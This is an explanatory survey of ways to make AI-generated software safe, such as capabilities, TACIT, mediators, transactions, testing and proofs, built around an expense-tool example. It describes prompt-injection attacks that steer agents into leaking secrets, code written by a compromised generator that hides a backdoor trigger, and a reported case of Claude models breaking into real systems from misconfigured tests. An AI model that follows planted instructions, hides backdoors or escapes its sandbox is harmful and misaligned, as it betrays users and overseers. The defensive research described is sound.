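| WebAssembly | The program runs in its own block of memory, in a format first made for web browsers | Everything except the functions that the surrounding program supplies | A flaw in the WebAssembly runtime, or a supplied function that does too much |

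WebAssembly comes closest to least privilege by default, because a program starts with no access to files or the network. A container usually starts with a small file system of its own, and whoever sets it up decides what else to connect. All isolation depends on correct set-up. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that a misconfiguration had left tests connected to the internet when they were supposed to be sealed off, and that Claude models had broken into real companies' systems from within those tests.

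The expense tool needs access to the mailbox and the expense system to do its task, and even a perfect sandbox can't stop it from misusing that access. It could copy a letter from a clinic into the claim's comment box. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example, in which an agent reads a private file and then calls an online model. The sandbox permits both steps, so it doesn't stop the agent from leaking the file's contents to the model.

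In the weekly notes *Bits and Bobs 2/2/26*, software entrepreneur Komoroske (2026) mocks people who thought the OpenClaw assistant was safe because it ran in a virtual machine, even though they had put all their sensitive data in the machine with it. Komoroske calls sandboxing "necessary but nowhere near sufficient". Sandboxing still protects the saved passwords and other files that the expense tool never needed.

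### The confused deputy

A program can misuse its access even if nobody wrote malicious code. In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy (1988) tells a "nearly true" story from about 1977 at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Anyone who ran Tymshare's compiler could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also recorded usage statistics in a file in its own directory, SYSX, so the staff had given it permission to write to any file there.

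Tymshare also kept its billing records in SYSX. One user learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the place to write debugging output. The operating system checked that the compiler was allowed to write there, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

The compiler is a *confused deputy*, a program that acts for someone else and mistakenly uses its own access on their behalf. It had permissions from two sources, the user and Tymshare, and no way of indicating which one it meant to use. Hardy goes through the obvious repairs and finds fault with each:

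- The compiler could refuse to write outside the user's own directory, but people had good reasons to send output elsewhere.
- It could refuse to write in SYSX, but some users were entitled to write there, and the directory didn't have that name when the programmers wrote the code.
- It could refuse to write to the billing file, but SYSX held other sensitive files, and the programmers would have to update the compiler whenever someone added one.

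Tymshare added a command that let a program choose which of its two permissions to use. Some programs soon needed more than two, and the command covered only access to files.

Capabilities remove the problem by joining the name of a resource to the permission to use it. The compiler holds a capability for the statistics file, and the user gives it another for the output file, which it uses to write the output. A user who may not write to the billing file has no capability for it to give the compiler, and the file's name alone does not grant access.

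An expense tool could easily become a confused deputy. Suppose it saves each receipt under the name the sender gave the attachment. A stranger could send an attachment whose name includes the path to the user's tax return, and the tool would overwrite the return. The stranger has no right to write to that file, but the tool does, because it runs under the user's account. If the tool instead held a capability for a single receipts folder, no file name could make it write anywhere else.

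A capability doesn't prevent misuse of the resource it covers, so the tool could still overwrite other receipts in the folder. The scheme also works only if everything else on the computer respects it. Hardy's later system, KeyKOS, used capabilities throughout. Hardy reports that systems built this way were usually smaller than conventional ones because capabilities replaced many separate security mechanisms. Systems that added capabilities to the old mechanisms sometimes had the disadvantages of both. On-demand software could have the same problem, since most of it runs on computers that rely on ambient authority.

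### TACIT: limits that the compiler checks

Odersky, who designed the programming language Scala, and colleagues avoid much of this difficulty by restricting the language in which the model writes. Their system, TACIT, works like this:

1. The agent writes a piece of Scala code to carry out the task, where it would normally call tools one at a time.
2. The Scala compiler checks the code under a restricted set of rules called safe mode.
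3. If the code breaks a rule, none of it runs. The agent receives the error messages and tries again.
4. If the code passes, TACIT runs it. The code can reach files, the network and other programs only through a fixed library, which hands out capabilities.

The check relies on *types*. A type describes the kind of value something is, such as a number or a list of emails, and compilers use types to reject mistakes like adding a number to a date. TACIT's types also list the capabilities a value can use. A function that writes text to a file called f has the type `String ->{f} Unit`, where `String` is the text it takes, `{f}` is the capability it uses, and `Unit` means it returns no useful result. A function whose type lists no capabilities is *pure*. It can calculate a result from its input, but it can't open a file, send a message or print anything.

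Safe mode bans the Scala features that would let a program hide a capability from the compiler. For example, code can't force the compiler to treat a value as another type, or look up functions by name while it runs.

Capabilities can also be temporary. Code that needs a folder receives a capability that works only inside one marked block. The code might, by mistake or on purpose, return a function meant to open the folder after the block ends. The compiler rejects such a program because the function's type lists the folder's capability.

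The library keeps secret data in a sealed wrapper called `Classified`. Generated code can't take the data out. It can only pass a function to the wrapper's `map` method, which applies the function to the data and seals the result. Because `map` accepts only pure functions, code with access to the secret can't send it anywhere. If the agent prints a sealed value, it gets back only `Classified(****)`, while the user's screen shows the contents.

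### The expense tool in this style

Odersky and colleagues tested TACIT with, among other things, a set of mail functions in which every search returns sealed emails. An expense tool could combine a function like that with one that sends a sealed claim to the employer:

```scala
// Fixed functions that people wrote and checked
def searchMail(query: String): Classified[List[Email]]
def submitClaim(claim: Classified[Claim]): Unit

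// The part that the model writes for this request
val mail = searchMail("receipt 2026")
val claim = mail.map { emails =>
  val amounts = emails.flatMap(e => findAmount(e.body))
  Claim(total = amounts.sum)
}
submitClaim(claim)
```

The model's code fetches the year's receipts in a sealed wrapper. `map` applies the function in braces inside the wrapper. That function uses `findAmount`, another pure function that the model would write, to extract the amount from each message, and then adds up the amounts. The last line passes the sealed claim to the expense system.

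Suppose a planted instruction makes the model add a line that emails the receipts to a stranger. This tool has no function for sending mail, so the compiler rejects the line. If it had one, sending mail would require a capability, and a function that used that capability inside the braces would no longer be pure. Moving the line outside the braces wouldn't work either, because the emails are still sealed there and a mail-sending function takes ordinary text.

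The model that writes the code never has to see the emails, so an instruction planted in one of them is unlikely to reach it. But receipts come in many formats, and fixed code may not find the amount in all of them. TACIT therefore lets the code pass sealed text to a second model that the user trusts, such as one running on their own computer, and seals the reply. A planted instruction could make the second model report the wrong amount, but that model has no tools, so it couldn't send the email anywhere.

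The weakest point is `submitClaim`, because it lets private data out by design. If a claim had a comment box, the model's code could copy the letter from the clinic into it. The compiler would accept this because the library's designers had allowed data to flow from the mailbox to the employer. A claim containing only a total is much safer, although code written to leak data could still hide a little information in the cents.

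Somebody also has to write the fixed functions before the person asks for the tool. Odersky and colleagues report that the reusable part of TACIT is about 1,000 lines of Scala, and that the functions for one airline's customer service took a few hundred more. A model can draft such functions, but the researchers want people to review them before use. The person relying on the tool can't do this work, so the mail provider, the employer or the assistant's maker would have to.

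### How well TACIT worked

For the main security test, Odersky and colleagues gave an agent a software project with a folder of secrets, including passwords for online services. They made 120 trials by pairing 12 ordinary tasks with 10 planted instructions each. In 11 more trials, the user asked for the secrets directly or pretended to have authority to see them. Two models each went through all 131 trials twice, once with the secrets sealed and once with them in plain text. A trial counted as a leak if any secret appeared in the agent's output.

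| Model and type of attack | Trials without a leak, secrets sealed | Trials without a leak, secrets in plain text |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, planted instructions (120) | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, requests from the user (11) | 100% | 81.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, all trials (131) | 100% | 98.5% |
| MiniMax M2.5, planted instructions (120) | 100% | 97.5% |
| MiniMax M2.5, requests from the user (11) | 100% | 27.3% |
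| MiniMax M2.5, all trials (131) | 100% | 91.6% |

The perfect scores are expected, because the compiler rejects any program that would show a secret to the agent. They indicate that TACIT had no obvious bugs. The unprotected scores are less reassuring than the totals suggest, because MiniMax revealed secrets in 8 of the 11 trials where the user asked for them.

The planted instructions are the more relevant attacks, because a user who wants an expense claim isn't trying to steal their own mail. Sonnet resisted all of them without TACIT, and MiniMax failed three times. But these ten attacks were fixed, and a determined attacker would keep trying new ones until one worked. A model's resistance may not hold up against that, whereas TACIT's protection doesn't depend on it.

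Sealing the secrets did not reduce the share of ordinary tasks the agents completed. Sonnet completed 99.2% with sealed secrets and 83.3% with plain ones, while MiniMax completed 90.0% and 88.3%. Odersky and colleagues think Sonnet's lower score with plain secrets may be an artefact of their set-up, because the model often ran out of time or stopped to warn the user about an attack.

They also tried AgentDojo, an existing set of attacks on agents that handle banking, office work, chat and travel. Only one of 1,926 attacks counted as a success. In that case the agent booked the right hotel but quoted a review that recommended another, and the test checked only whether the other hotel's name appeared.

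TACIT's completion rates on these tasks sometimes differed widely from those of CaMeL, an earlier defence that tracks data while a program runs, although Odersky and colleagues describe the two as comparably useful. With OpenAI's o4-mini, TACIT completed 52.9% of the office tasks and CaMeL 81.4%. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, TACIT completed 64.3% of the travel tasks and CaMeL 1.4%.

The models did about as well writing restricted Scala as they did calling tools in the usual way. On simulated customer-service tasks, three models scored between 0.8 and 3.7 percentage points higher with TACIT than with ordinary tool calls. On a set of 300 real programming problems, MiniMax solved 41.7% with TACIT and 43.3% without it. At most 8% of the programs in the customer-service tests failed to compile at first, and the models usually fixed them in one or two attempts.

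### What TACIT leaves open

TACIT doesn't check whether a program gives the right answer. The sketch above would compile even though it would add up both receipts for one hotel stay. TACIT can also make errors harder to spot, because if the code inside `map` crashes, it hides the error message in case it contains a secret. The agent may then act as if the code worked, while the user sees nothing.

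Sealed data can also leak through timing. Code inside `map` could run for a second if a message mentions a clinic and finish at once otherwise, so an observer could tell from the delay whether the message mentions one. TACIT does not try to prevent this.

Programs outside Scala are a bigger gap in practice. An expense tool might need a separate program to turn PDF receipts into text. TACIT can restrict which programs the tool may start, but it can't control what they do after that. Odersky and colleagues recommend allowing only specific, safe commands and putting a sandbox around the whole system. A sandbox without network access would keep the PDF program from sending the receipts anywhere.

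The guarantee also depends on TACIT's trusted computing base, which includes the compiler, the library, the system that runs the code and any local model that handles secrets. A compiler with a back door like Thompson's could let any code through. Computer-checked proofs show that the basic type system is sound, but nobody has yet proved the same for safe mode. Relying on these components is more reasonable than relying on a program that nobody has read, because many people can examine the same compiler.

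### LACUNA and Agent libOS

*LACUNA* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) extends TACIT's approach to holes that a model fills while a program is running, as in Marron and Barr's A-JIT. The programmer states the type of value each hole needs, and the compiler checks the model's code as if the programmer had typed it there. The code can use only what is available at that point, so programmers control its access by choosing what to make available there.

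In LACUNA, as in TACIT, the compiler checks all of the code before any of it runs. Suppose the first line files the expense claim and the second contains a type error. An ordinary Python program could file the claim and then crash. LACUNA would reject both lines, and the agent could try again without filing the claim twice.

LACUNA's results were weaker than TACIT's. With DeepSeek V4 Flash, LACUNA solved 76.0% of 392 customer-service tasks, while ordinary tool use solved 90.0%, although the paper describes LACUNA as "on par" with ordinary tool use. A weaker model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, did poorly with both methods, and in one area the compiler rejected 89% of the model's code. LACUNA also let through 8 of 1,898 AgentDojo attacks. Zhao and colleagues explain that an attacker can still steer the model into misusing access that the task requires, and that a programmer who grants too much access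 makes this easier.

*Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) puts the checks in the system that runs the code, so they happen during each action and don't depend on a special type system. An agent can write new tools for itself in TypeScript, but these tools can reach the rest of the system only through a single checked call. A new tool therefore gives the agent a new way to request actions but no new permissions. For each action, the agent must hold a capability, and the action must fall within both the current task's limits and the budget. A person's approval can't make up for a missing capability.

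Agent libOS also labels data by sensitivity, among other things. When an agent combines several pieces of data, the result takes the highest sensitivity among them. Before data leaves, the system checks its label against a list of approved destinations. For some destinations, a person can approve a one-time release of one exact piece of data.

In 33 scripted tasks, Zhang's tests of Agent libOS found no unauthorised effects and no wrongly refused actions, out of 119 in each case. It also behaved safely in all 12 runs of longer workflows with a real model. These tests are too small to show how it would perform against determined attackers, and Zhang states that it is not as strong a sandbox as an operating system's kernel can provide. For on-demand software, its main advantage over TACIT is that the model can write in a language that is far more common in its training data. However, unlike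 TACIT, it cannot reject a leak before the program starts.

### Attaching rules to data

Sealed emails and sensitivity labels both attach the restriction to the data, and it stays there whichever program handles the data. Most software today attaches permissions to the application instead. Web browsers are the most familiar example. Under the *same-origin policy*, a browser treats each website as a separate *origin*, defined by its protocol, name and port number, and a page from one origin can't read data that belongs to another. Without this rule, any page a person visited could read the webmail open in the next tab.

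The rule doesn't control what a website does with data it already has. *Why Aggregators Ate the Internet* (Komoroske, 2025) argues that this design can safely allow only two sides of an "iron triangle": sensitive data, network access, and code from strangers. A program that combines all three can steal the data. People who let an app see their photos are therefore trusting its makers, and any later owners, not to misuse them.

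Komoroske also blames the same-origin policy for the size of the largest technology companies. Moving data between isolated apps is tedious, so people put everything into the service that already has most of it, which makes that service more useful. AI could produce many small personal programs, but each would either start without the person's data or need their complete trust. On-demand software does face this problem, since the expense tool has all three sides of the triangle.

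The historical argument is less convincing. The same-origin policy doesn't stop two companies from exchanging data if both want to, and large companies have commercial reasons for making it hard for users to leave. Komoroske is also the chief executive of Common Tools, which is building the kind of system the essay recommends.

In that system, each piece of data would carry its own rules. The rules for a photo might allow analysis on the person's own device but not transmission, and those for an email might allow reading but not forwarding. Komoroske would enforce the rules with trusted execution environments, so that data could go to a remote computer only if that computer proved it was running software known to follow them. That software would still have to track the data through every calculation, and Komoroske doesn't explain how. TACIT's wrapper and Agent libOS's labels are two possible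 ways to do this, and both work in prototypes.

Writing the rules may be harder than enforcing them. A rule that lets programs read emails but never forward their contents would block the expense claim, because the claim contains amounts from the emails. The person needs an exception for receipts, which requires a way to identify them. If the generated code identifies them, the rule depends on the code it was meant to restrain. A trusted component could do it instead, but it would have to recognise receipts from every hotel and airline without letting through the letter from the clinic.

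It is also hard to set rules for sharing results calculated from several pieces of data. Komoroske suggests that a calendar could allow programs to share only combined, anonymous findings. A total of forty receipts reveals little about any one of them, but if the only receipt is from a clinic, the total reveals the clinic's bill. Agent libOS avoids such leaks by applying the strictest rule attached to any of the data used, but this can leave an ordinary expense claim as restricted as its most private receipt. Someone would then have to release each claim by hand, which brings back the approval prompts that people click through without reading.

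Hardy saw that as people kept amending access rules, every exception that let a program open more files created security holes in programs that had been safe, and every new restriction broke programs that people relied on. Tymshare's conditions for opening a file contained fourteen "and"s and "or"s when Hardy last wrote them down. Those rules covered only files on one company's computers. Rules for personal data would have to cover mail, photos, calendars and money, for people who have never written an access rule.

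Someone who asks for a tool in one sentence is unlikely to write access rules for it, so most people would use whatever rules their mail provider or employer had chosen. Those defaults could work well for common jobs such as expense claims, but they may not fit unusual requests, which are the main reason to have software written on demand. A model could draft rules to suit each request. But if the same model also wrote the code, a planted instruction could make it both loosen the rules and add code that exploits the change.

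## Can each action be checked against the request before it takes effect?

Even perfectly enforced access rules would let the expense tool file a claim for $1,420 when the right total is $1,240. Sandbox designers usually leave such errors out of their guarantees. *Airlock* (2026), which describes a sandbox for agents that may be hostile, excludes wrong answers and misuse of services the user has authorised.

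Catching an action that is permitted but wrong requires comparing it with what the person asked for. Hu, Goel and Bindschaedler (2026), in *Don't Trust the Code, Check Its Effects*, propose doing this just before the action happens. In their design, the generated code only plans actions. Only a fixed mediator, written by people, can perform them, and it performs an action only if a specification would have produced that action for that request.

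Liu and colleagues could test their generated key-value stores and regenerate any that failed, because a failed test only meant another run. Hu and colleagues consider low-level systems code whose mistakes cannot be undone, written by a generator that may be hostile.

### How the mediator checks a disk write

Their example is a *device driver*, the program that turns the kernel's requests into commands for a piece of hardware. Suppose the kernel asks the driver to write eight blocks of data from memory area B to a disk, starting at block 100. The specification fixes the operation, the starting block, the length and the memory area, because all four are in the kernel's request. The driver may choose only which free slot in the disk's command queue to use.

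1. **Dispatch.** The mediator passes the request to the driver and keeps its own record of it.
2. **Observe.** The driver asks for the information it needs, such as which slots are free. The mediator replies and attaches a token, an unforgeable value tied to this request and to the state of the queue at that moment. The token expires after a while, and a later observation cancels it.
3. **Propose.** The driver submits one complete command together with its token.
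4. **Validate.** The mediator locks the state so that nothing can change during the check. It rejects the command if the token is expired or already used, or if the state has changed since the driver looked. It then compares the four fixed fields with its own record of the request and checks that the chosen slot was free. This uses up the token even if the command fails, so the driver can't submit it again.
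5. **Commit.** The mediator sends the command to the disk, reads the result itself, records it and reports back to the kernel.

Now suppose the driver tries to write the same data to block 200. That would overwrite other data, which no later version of the driver could restore. Most other safeguards would let the command through, because block 200 is a legitimate address. Hardware that limits which memory the disk can read would allow it, since the data still comes from B. The driver's tests may never have tried this address, and a monitor that checks only the general rules for using the disk safely can't detect that the block is wrong. The mediator compares the command with the request, which was for block 100, and rejects it before anything reaches the disk.

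The driver must be able to reach the disk only through the mediator, so it runs in a sandbox that blocks every other connection. A model can then rewrite the driver any number of times without anyone examining the new versions, because they have no more power than the old one.

### Which parts of an expense claim can be checked

The disk check works because the kernel's request already contains the right block number. A person who types one sentence supplies much less information, so a mediator between the expense tool and the employer's system could check only some parts of a claim.

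| Part of the claim | Where the mediator could find the right value | What it could check |
|---|---|---|
| Action | The request | That the tool files one claim and does nothing else |
| Payee | The employer's record of who is logged in | That the money goes to this person |
| Year | The request | The dates, once the specification settles cases such as a December purchase with a January receipt |
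| Attachments | The mailbox | That each is a real message from that year, but not that it is a work receipt or that none is missing |
| Total | Not in the request | Nothing, unless the mediator can read the receipts |
| Comment | Not in the request | Nothing, unless the specification requires an empty box |

The total matters most, and the mediator can't derive it from the request. To check the total, the mediator would have to find the receipts and read the amounts, which is most of the expense tool's job. It would then be a second expense tool that someone would also need a reason to trust.

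This problem has partial solutions. If hotels sent invoices in a standard machine-readable format, a short fixed program could add up the amounts and refuse a claim that listed the same invoice number twice. Or the person could approve a total of $1,240, which would make the total a fixed field like the block number, as in Santos-Grueiro's commit-time authorization.

### Six conditions for checking actions

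Hu and colleagues set out six conditions for this kind of mediation. They compare a disk driver's commands, which meet the conditions, with a file system's individual block writes. Creating a single folder can take several of these writes.

| Condition | What the mediator needs | Passes | Fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legibility | To tell from one action which operation it belongs to | A disk command labelled as a write | A change to a folder's block, which could be part of creating, deleting or renaming something |
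| Observable inputs | To see everything the rule depends on | The memory area that the kernel authorised for this write | A rule about who may create a folder, since a block write doesn't include the user's identity |
| Grouping | To tell which actions belong to one request, and their order | One command that completes one request | Unlabelled writes from several operations, mixed together |
| Completeness | To have every outside change pass through it | A disk that can reach only memory the mediator has authorised | A driver that can change shared memory directly |
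| Enumerable outcomes | A full list of possible results | A write that ends in success, an error or a partial write | A device that can return a result nobody listed |
| Explicit durability | A visible step that makes a change survive a crash | A separate command to save data permanently, which the disk confirms | Data that survives only if the writes happened to reach the disk in the right order |

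Engineers can usually meet the last three conditions with enough work, but the first three depend mainly on the level at which the mediator operates. A mediator that sees only block writes would have to reimplement much of the file system to reconstruct the operations behind them. Checking works better one level up, where a program asks to "create this folder" on behalf of a named user.

The same choice arises with the expense tool. If the employer's system accepts a "submit claim" command with named fields, a mediator can read it. If an assistant files the claim by moving a mouse around a web page, the mediator receives only clicks, and a click at the same spot might save a draft or submit the claim.

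### Permission and correctness

Hu and colleagues sort existing safeguards by when they check and what they check.

| | Is the action permitted? | Is it what the specification would produce? |
|---|---|---|
| At admission: before the code runs, and again for each new version | Fixed lists of allowed operations; the Linux kernel's check on small add-on programs | Proofs about the code; tests derived from a specification |
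| At commit: before each action, whichever version is running | Sandboxes; monitors that enforce safe use of a device | Hu and colleagues' mediator |

TACIT, the restricted form of Scala, belongs in the top left cell because its compiler rejects code that exceeds its permissions. Agent libOS belongs in the bottom left because it checks each action as it happens. Neither would detect that $1,420 is the wrong total. Commit-time authorization comes close to the bottom right cell when a person has approved the exact claim, because that approval serves as the specification.

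Hu and colleagues describe the mediator in a position paper, with no implementation, formal proof or measurements, so nobody knows how large it would be or how much it would slow a disk. They concede that it is fair to doubt whether the method would be worthwhile even for drivers, and they don't claim that it needs less trusted code than verifying the driver would.

Older systems suggest that checking actions before they take effect can be fast. *Device Driver Safety Through a Reference Validation Mechanism* (Williams, Reynolds and colleagues, 2008) moved drivers out of the kernel and checked every command against a safety specification for the device. A network card handled about as much traffic as it did with a trusted Linux driver, although the checks used more of the processor. *Recon* (2012) checked file systems while they were running and found corruption as effectively as the standard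 offline checker, with little slowdown. But neither system compared an action with the request that led to it, so both could miss a well-formed write to the wrong place.

A working mediator would also enforce a faulty specification. Suppose the specification for expense claims requires the total to equal the sum of all the year's receipts, and one hotel sends two receipts for each stay. The mediator would then accept a claim that counts each stay there twice and reject one from a better tool that left out the duplicates.

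The mediator also cannot make the generated code do its job. A driver can propose nothing, or always choose the slowest permitted option. An expense tool could let the deadline pass, or attach only the three smallest receipts. Hu and colleagues suggest deadlines, limits or a fallback program. A fallback is practical for a disk, which can use a standard driver, but someone who asked for a new tool may have no other program that does the task.

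### Delaying an action or undoing it

Another approach is to let the code run but keep its actions provisional until the whole task succeeds. Databases have long done this with *transactions*, groups of changes that either all take effect or all fail. This is harder when a program acts on the outside world, because some actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone.

Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), in *Atomix*, sort an agent's actions by whether someone can undo or delay them:

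- The system carries out *reversible* actions, such as a refundable hotel booking, at once and cancels them if the task fails.
- It holds back *bufferable* actions, such as writing a local file, and discards them on failure.
- It also holds back *irreversible* actions, such as sending an email or a payment, until the rest of the task is ready to become final.

For the expense tool, saving a draft claim is reversible, but emailing a manager is not. Submitting a claim may be reversible until the employer pays it.

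Mohammadi and colleagues tested this on 500 workflows that were set to send an email but should have been cancelled. Atomix sent none of the emails. A system that relied only on undoing actions sent 400, and one that restored an earlier state and tried again sent 200. In a matching test with 500 valid emails, all the systems delivered every email. Two older methods also sent no invalid emails, but they needed more custom code for each tool.

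Atomix depends on someone labelling each action correctly. When the researchers mislabelled the email action, 300 of the 500 invalid messages went out.

Undoing an action takes preparation. In *CoAgent* (2026), each tool has one part that saves what an undo would need, a second that does the work and a third that reverses it. A tool that deletes a database, for example, copies it first. Emails and payments can't be reversed this way, so the system delays them until agents earlier in the queue have finished. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that run for long periods, found that the ability to reverse earlier decisions was the rarest capability it looked for, and that few systems could undo effects outside themselves.

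*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) delays the effects of an agent's actions so that the task can be checked as a whole. The agent changes a copy of the user's files, and its outgoing messages wait in an outbox. Cordon records which results came from which sources, then checks the combination against a set of rules before releasing anything. In the paper's example, an agent reads system logs that contain a secret key, summarises them and posts the summary to a team's chat. Each step looks reasonable, but together they could expose the key. Cordon could likewise trace a claim's comment back to a letter from a clinic.

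Chen and colleagues tried 45 workflows that each led to a harmful action. With no protection, all 45 actions took effect. Methods modelled on existing defences stopped 14 and detected another five too late, while Cordon stopped all 45. The researchers designed the workflows around five kinds of risk that Cordon's rules address, so this result is little evidence of how well it stops other kinds of harm. Cordon didn't reduce success on two sets of ordinary tasks.

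Cordon's effect on speed depended on whether risky steps were approved or rejected. The average risky workflow took 25.6 seconds without Cordon. With Cordon, it took 31.4 seconds, including the wait for approval, when the testers' policy was to approve every risky step, and 23.6 seconds when the policy was to reject them, because rejection ended some runs early.

Delaying an action gives the system time to check it but doesn't determine whether it is right. Mohammadi and colleagues showed this with 22 invalid changes. Atomix alone made all 22 final, but none became final once the researchers added a check written for the purpose. A comparison with the original request, like the one Hu and colleagues propose, could be added at the same point. For the expense tool, that comparison would still require the right total.

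### When the reply never arrives

Even a correct action can go wrong if the connection fails. Suppose the expense tool submits a claim and gets no reply. The employer's system has either received the claim or not, but the tool doesn't know which. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, work through the same problem with an invoice:

- If the program pays again, it may pay twice.
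- If it assumes that the payment went through, the invoice may stay unpaid.
- If it asks for a refund to be safe, it may receive one for a payment that never happened.

Even carefully written code cannot settle this without help from the service. The employer's system could accept an identifier with each claim and ignore a second claim with the same one, or it could let the tool look up whether the first claim arrived. In *From Evidence to Effect*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe a system they built that looks up such an identifier before it tries again.

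Programs often can't tell whether a service offers this help. Trofimov and Novikov examined the descriptions of 98,291 tools available to agents through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to outside services. The standard's labels can mark a tool as safe to repeat, but they have no place for an identifier or a way to look up a result. Only 12.9% of the tools had a meaningful label indicating whether they could destroy something. Some of the tools may well handle repeated requests safely even though their descriptions don't mention it.

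Services would also have to cooperate to make several irreversible actions succeed or fail together. If the expense system accepts a claim and the mail service then fails, the tool has filed the claim without notifying the manager. Withdrawing the claim might not undo its effects, because someone may already have acted on it. Trofimov and Novikov give the example of a supplier who starts work on an offer that the sender then withdraws.

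### Correct actions that add up to a loss

Checking actions one at a time can also miss a problem in their total. *The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi and Bindschaedler, 2026) reports a simulation of fifty purchasing agents, each able to place orders of up to $50,000, at a company willing to risk losing $250,000 in all. When a price alert prompted many agents to buy at once, every order passed its own check, but together the orders put 2.4 times the company's limit at risk on average. With a thousand agents, the figure was 48 times the limit.

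The proposed remedy is a shared budget. Before each order, a trusted component estimates how much money the company could not recover if the order went wrong, and it refuses the order if the running total would exceed the limit. In the main simulation, the budget kept every run within the limit but let through only 14% of the orders that the price alert triggered. The company can still lose more than it planned if the estimates are too low or if many orders go wrong for the same reason.

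An employer could face a similar problem if a thousand employees asked the same model for an expense tool and most of the tools counted hotel receipts twice. Each claim might look plausible on its own. A shared budget would cap the loss, but it would also block correct claims that arrived after the money ran out.

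## Can the code be verified before it runs?

A shared budget limits what a thousand faulty expense tools can cost an employer, but it would be better to find the double-counted hotel receipts before any of the tools ran. An *admission check* examines a program before anyone lets it run. It could be a set of tests, a review by a second model, or a mathematical proof that the program meets a specification. Proof is the strongest of these and testing the weakest, but proof also requires the most from whoever sets up the check.

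### Testing

The earlier rule for clean runs also applies to tests. If *n* independent tests all pass, the failure rate is below about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. That limit is 1% after 300 passing tests, and lowering it to 0.1% takes 3,000.

The test runs have to resemble the program's real work, and somebody has to know the correct result of each. For the expense tool, that means 300 realistic mailboxes with known totals, but the person has one mailbox and perhaps last year's claim. A model could invent the other mailboxes, but if it wrote the tool without accounting for hotels that send two receipts, it may well leave them out of the tests too.

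A program can pass a respectable test and still have a serious fault. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026), AI agents attempted 69 versions of a program that decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. The researchers kept the 48 versions that passed 200 random tests and ran them on a million more inputs. Of these, 27 never failed, but the worst failed 10,469 times, or about 1%. This is consistent with the formula, which only limits the failure rate to 1.5% after 200 clean tests. A program as faulty as the worst one would pass 200 tests about one time in eight.

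The limit is also an average over the inputs the testers happen to draw, so it gives no protection against a hidden trigger. Suppose a compromised generator writes a tool that leaks the user's mailbox when it reads a particular eight-digit invoice number. If each of 300 tests uses a random number, the chance that any test triggers the leak is about three in a million. The attacker, who knows the number, can email it to the user at any time. Hu and colleagues assume this kind of generator in their work on device drivers, which is one reason they don't rely on tests.

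### Review by a second model

A second model that reads the code might notice a branch that no test would reach. Its approval is weaker evidence that the code is correct if it tends to make the same mistakes as the model that wrote the code. Suppose the first model gets 1 program in 20 wrong. If the reviewer misses 1 in 20 of those faulty programs, 1 program in 400 is both faulty and approved. If the reviewer misses half of them because the two models make similar mistakes, the figure is 1 in 40.

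Engineers faced this problem long before language models existed. In *N-version programming*, several teams write the same program separately, and the system runs every version and uses the majority's answer. The method works extremely well if the versions fail independently. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether they do. They had 27 students at two universities write the same missile program from one specification without talking to one another. On a million random inputs, the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

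Ron and colleagues repeated that experiment with AI agents in place of the students. The versions came from five agent products and were in three programming languages. If failures had been independent, two or more versions should have failed together on about 115 of the million inputs, but they did so on 429. Using different languages didn't prevent shared failures. There were 146 pairs of versions in different languages where both had failed at least once, and in 81 of those pairs, both versions failed on exactly the same inputs.

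Much of the overlap came from one geometry error. The program had to decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, which means finding the smallest circle that covers them. Many versions instead calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which is much larger than the smallest covering circle when the points are nearly in a line.

Voting still reduced the average number of failures per million from 387 for a single version to 131 for a group of three. The worst group failed 419 times, compared with 10,469 for the worst single version. Voting eliminated rare mistakes by individual programs, but it couldn't correct one that most of the group had made.

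In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern across 12 models and 224 contest problems. Voting among five programs raised the share of fully correct results from 88% to 91%, less than half the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When one model had written all the programs, voting achieved less than 30% of the possible gain. The choice of models mattered much more than the programming language or prompt wording.

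Both experiments measured how models write programs, and reviewing is a different task. A model might spot a mistake in someone else's code that it would have made itself. But if it misreads the request in the same way as the writer, it will see nothing wrong with the result. In Deng and colleagues' tests, asking an agent to review its own changes hardly reduced how often old flaws returned.

It is probably best to get the second opinion from a different company's model. The person could also follow *Conjure*'s suggestion by having that model write its own expense tool and comparing the totals. The two experiments show why matching totals are weaker evidence than they look.

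### A proof that comes with the program

Unlike a test, which covers one input, a proof can cover every input. In 1996 George Necula and Peter Lee proposed *proof-carrying code*, in which whoever produces a program also supplies a proof that it is safe. Their example was a packet filter, a small program that selects which network packets an application receives. For speed, the filter runs inside the operating system's kernel, where a faulty or malicious one could overwrite the kernel's data.

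1. The kernel publishes a safety policy. For instance, a filter may use only the memory that holds the packet and a small scratch area.
2. The producer writes the filter in machine code, uses a theorem prover to show that it obeys the policy, and attaches the proof.
3. The kernel checks that every step of the proof is valid and that the proof concerns this exact code.
4. If the check succeeds, the kernel runs the filter at full speed without any further checks.

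Finding a proof can be very hard, but checking one is quick and mechanical. The kernel therefore doesn't have to trust the code's producer or even know who it is. If an attacker alters the code or the proof, either the check fails or the code still obeys the policy. This makes proof checking attractive for code from a model that nobody can inspect.

The guarantee covers only what the policy specifies. A filter with a valid proof can't damage the kernel's memory, but it may still pick out the wrong packets. TACIT's type checking gives a similar guarantee about what code can reach. Showing that the expense tool claims the right amount would take a fuller specification. Such specifications usually have a *precondition*, which describes the inputs the program must handle, and a *postcondition*, which describes how its output must relate to the input.

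### Models that write proofs

Proofs took so much work to write that this approach was long limited to a few important systems. *Inductive Deductive Synthesis* (Agarwal, Krentsel and colleagues, 2026) cites a proof for one key-value store that took experts 9 to 12 months. Models have greatly reduced that work.

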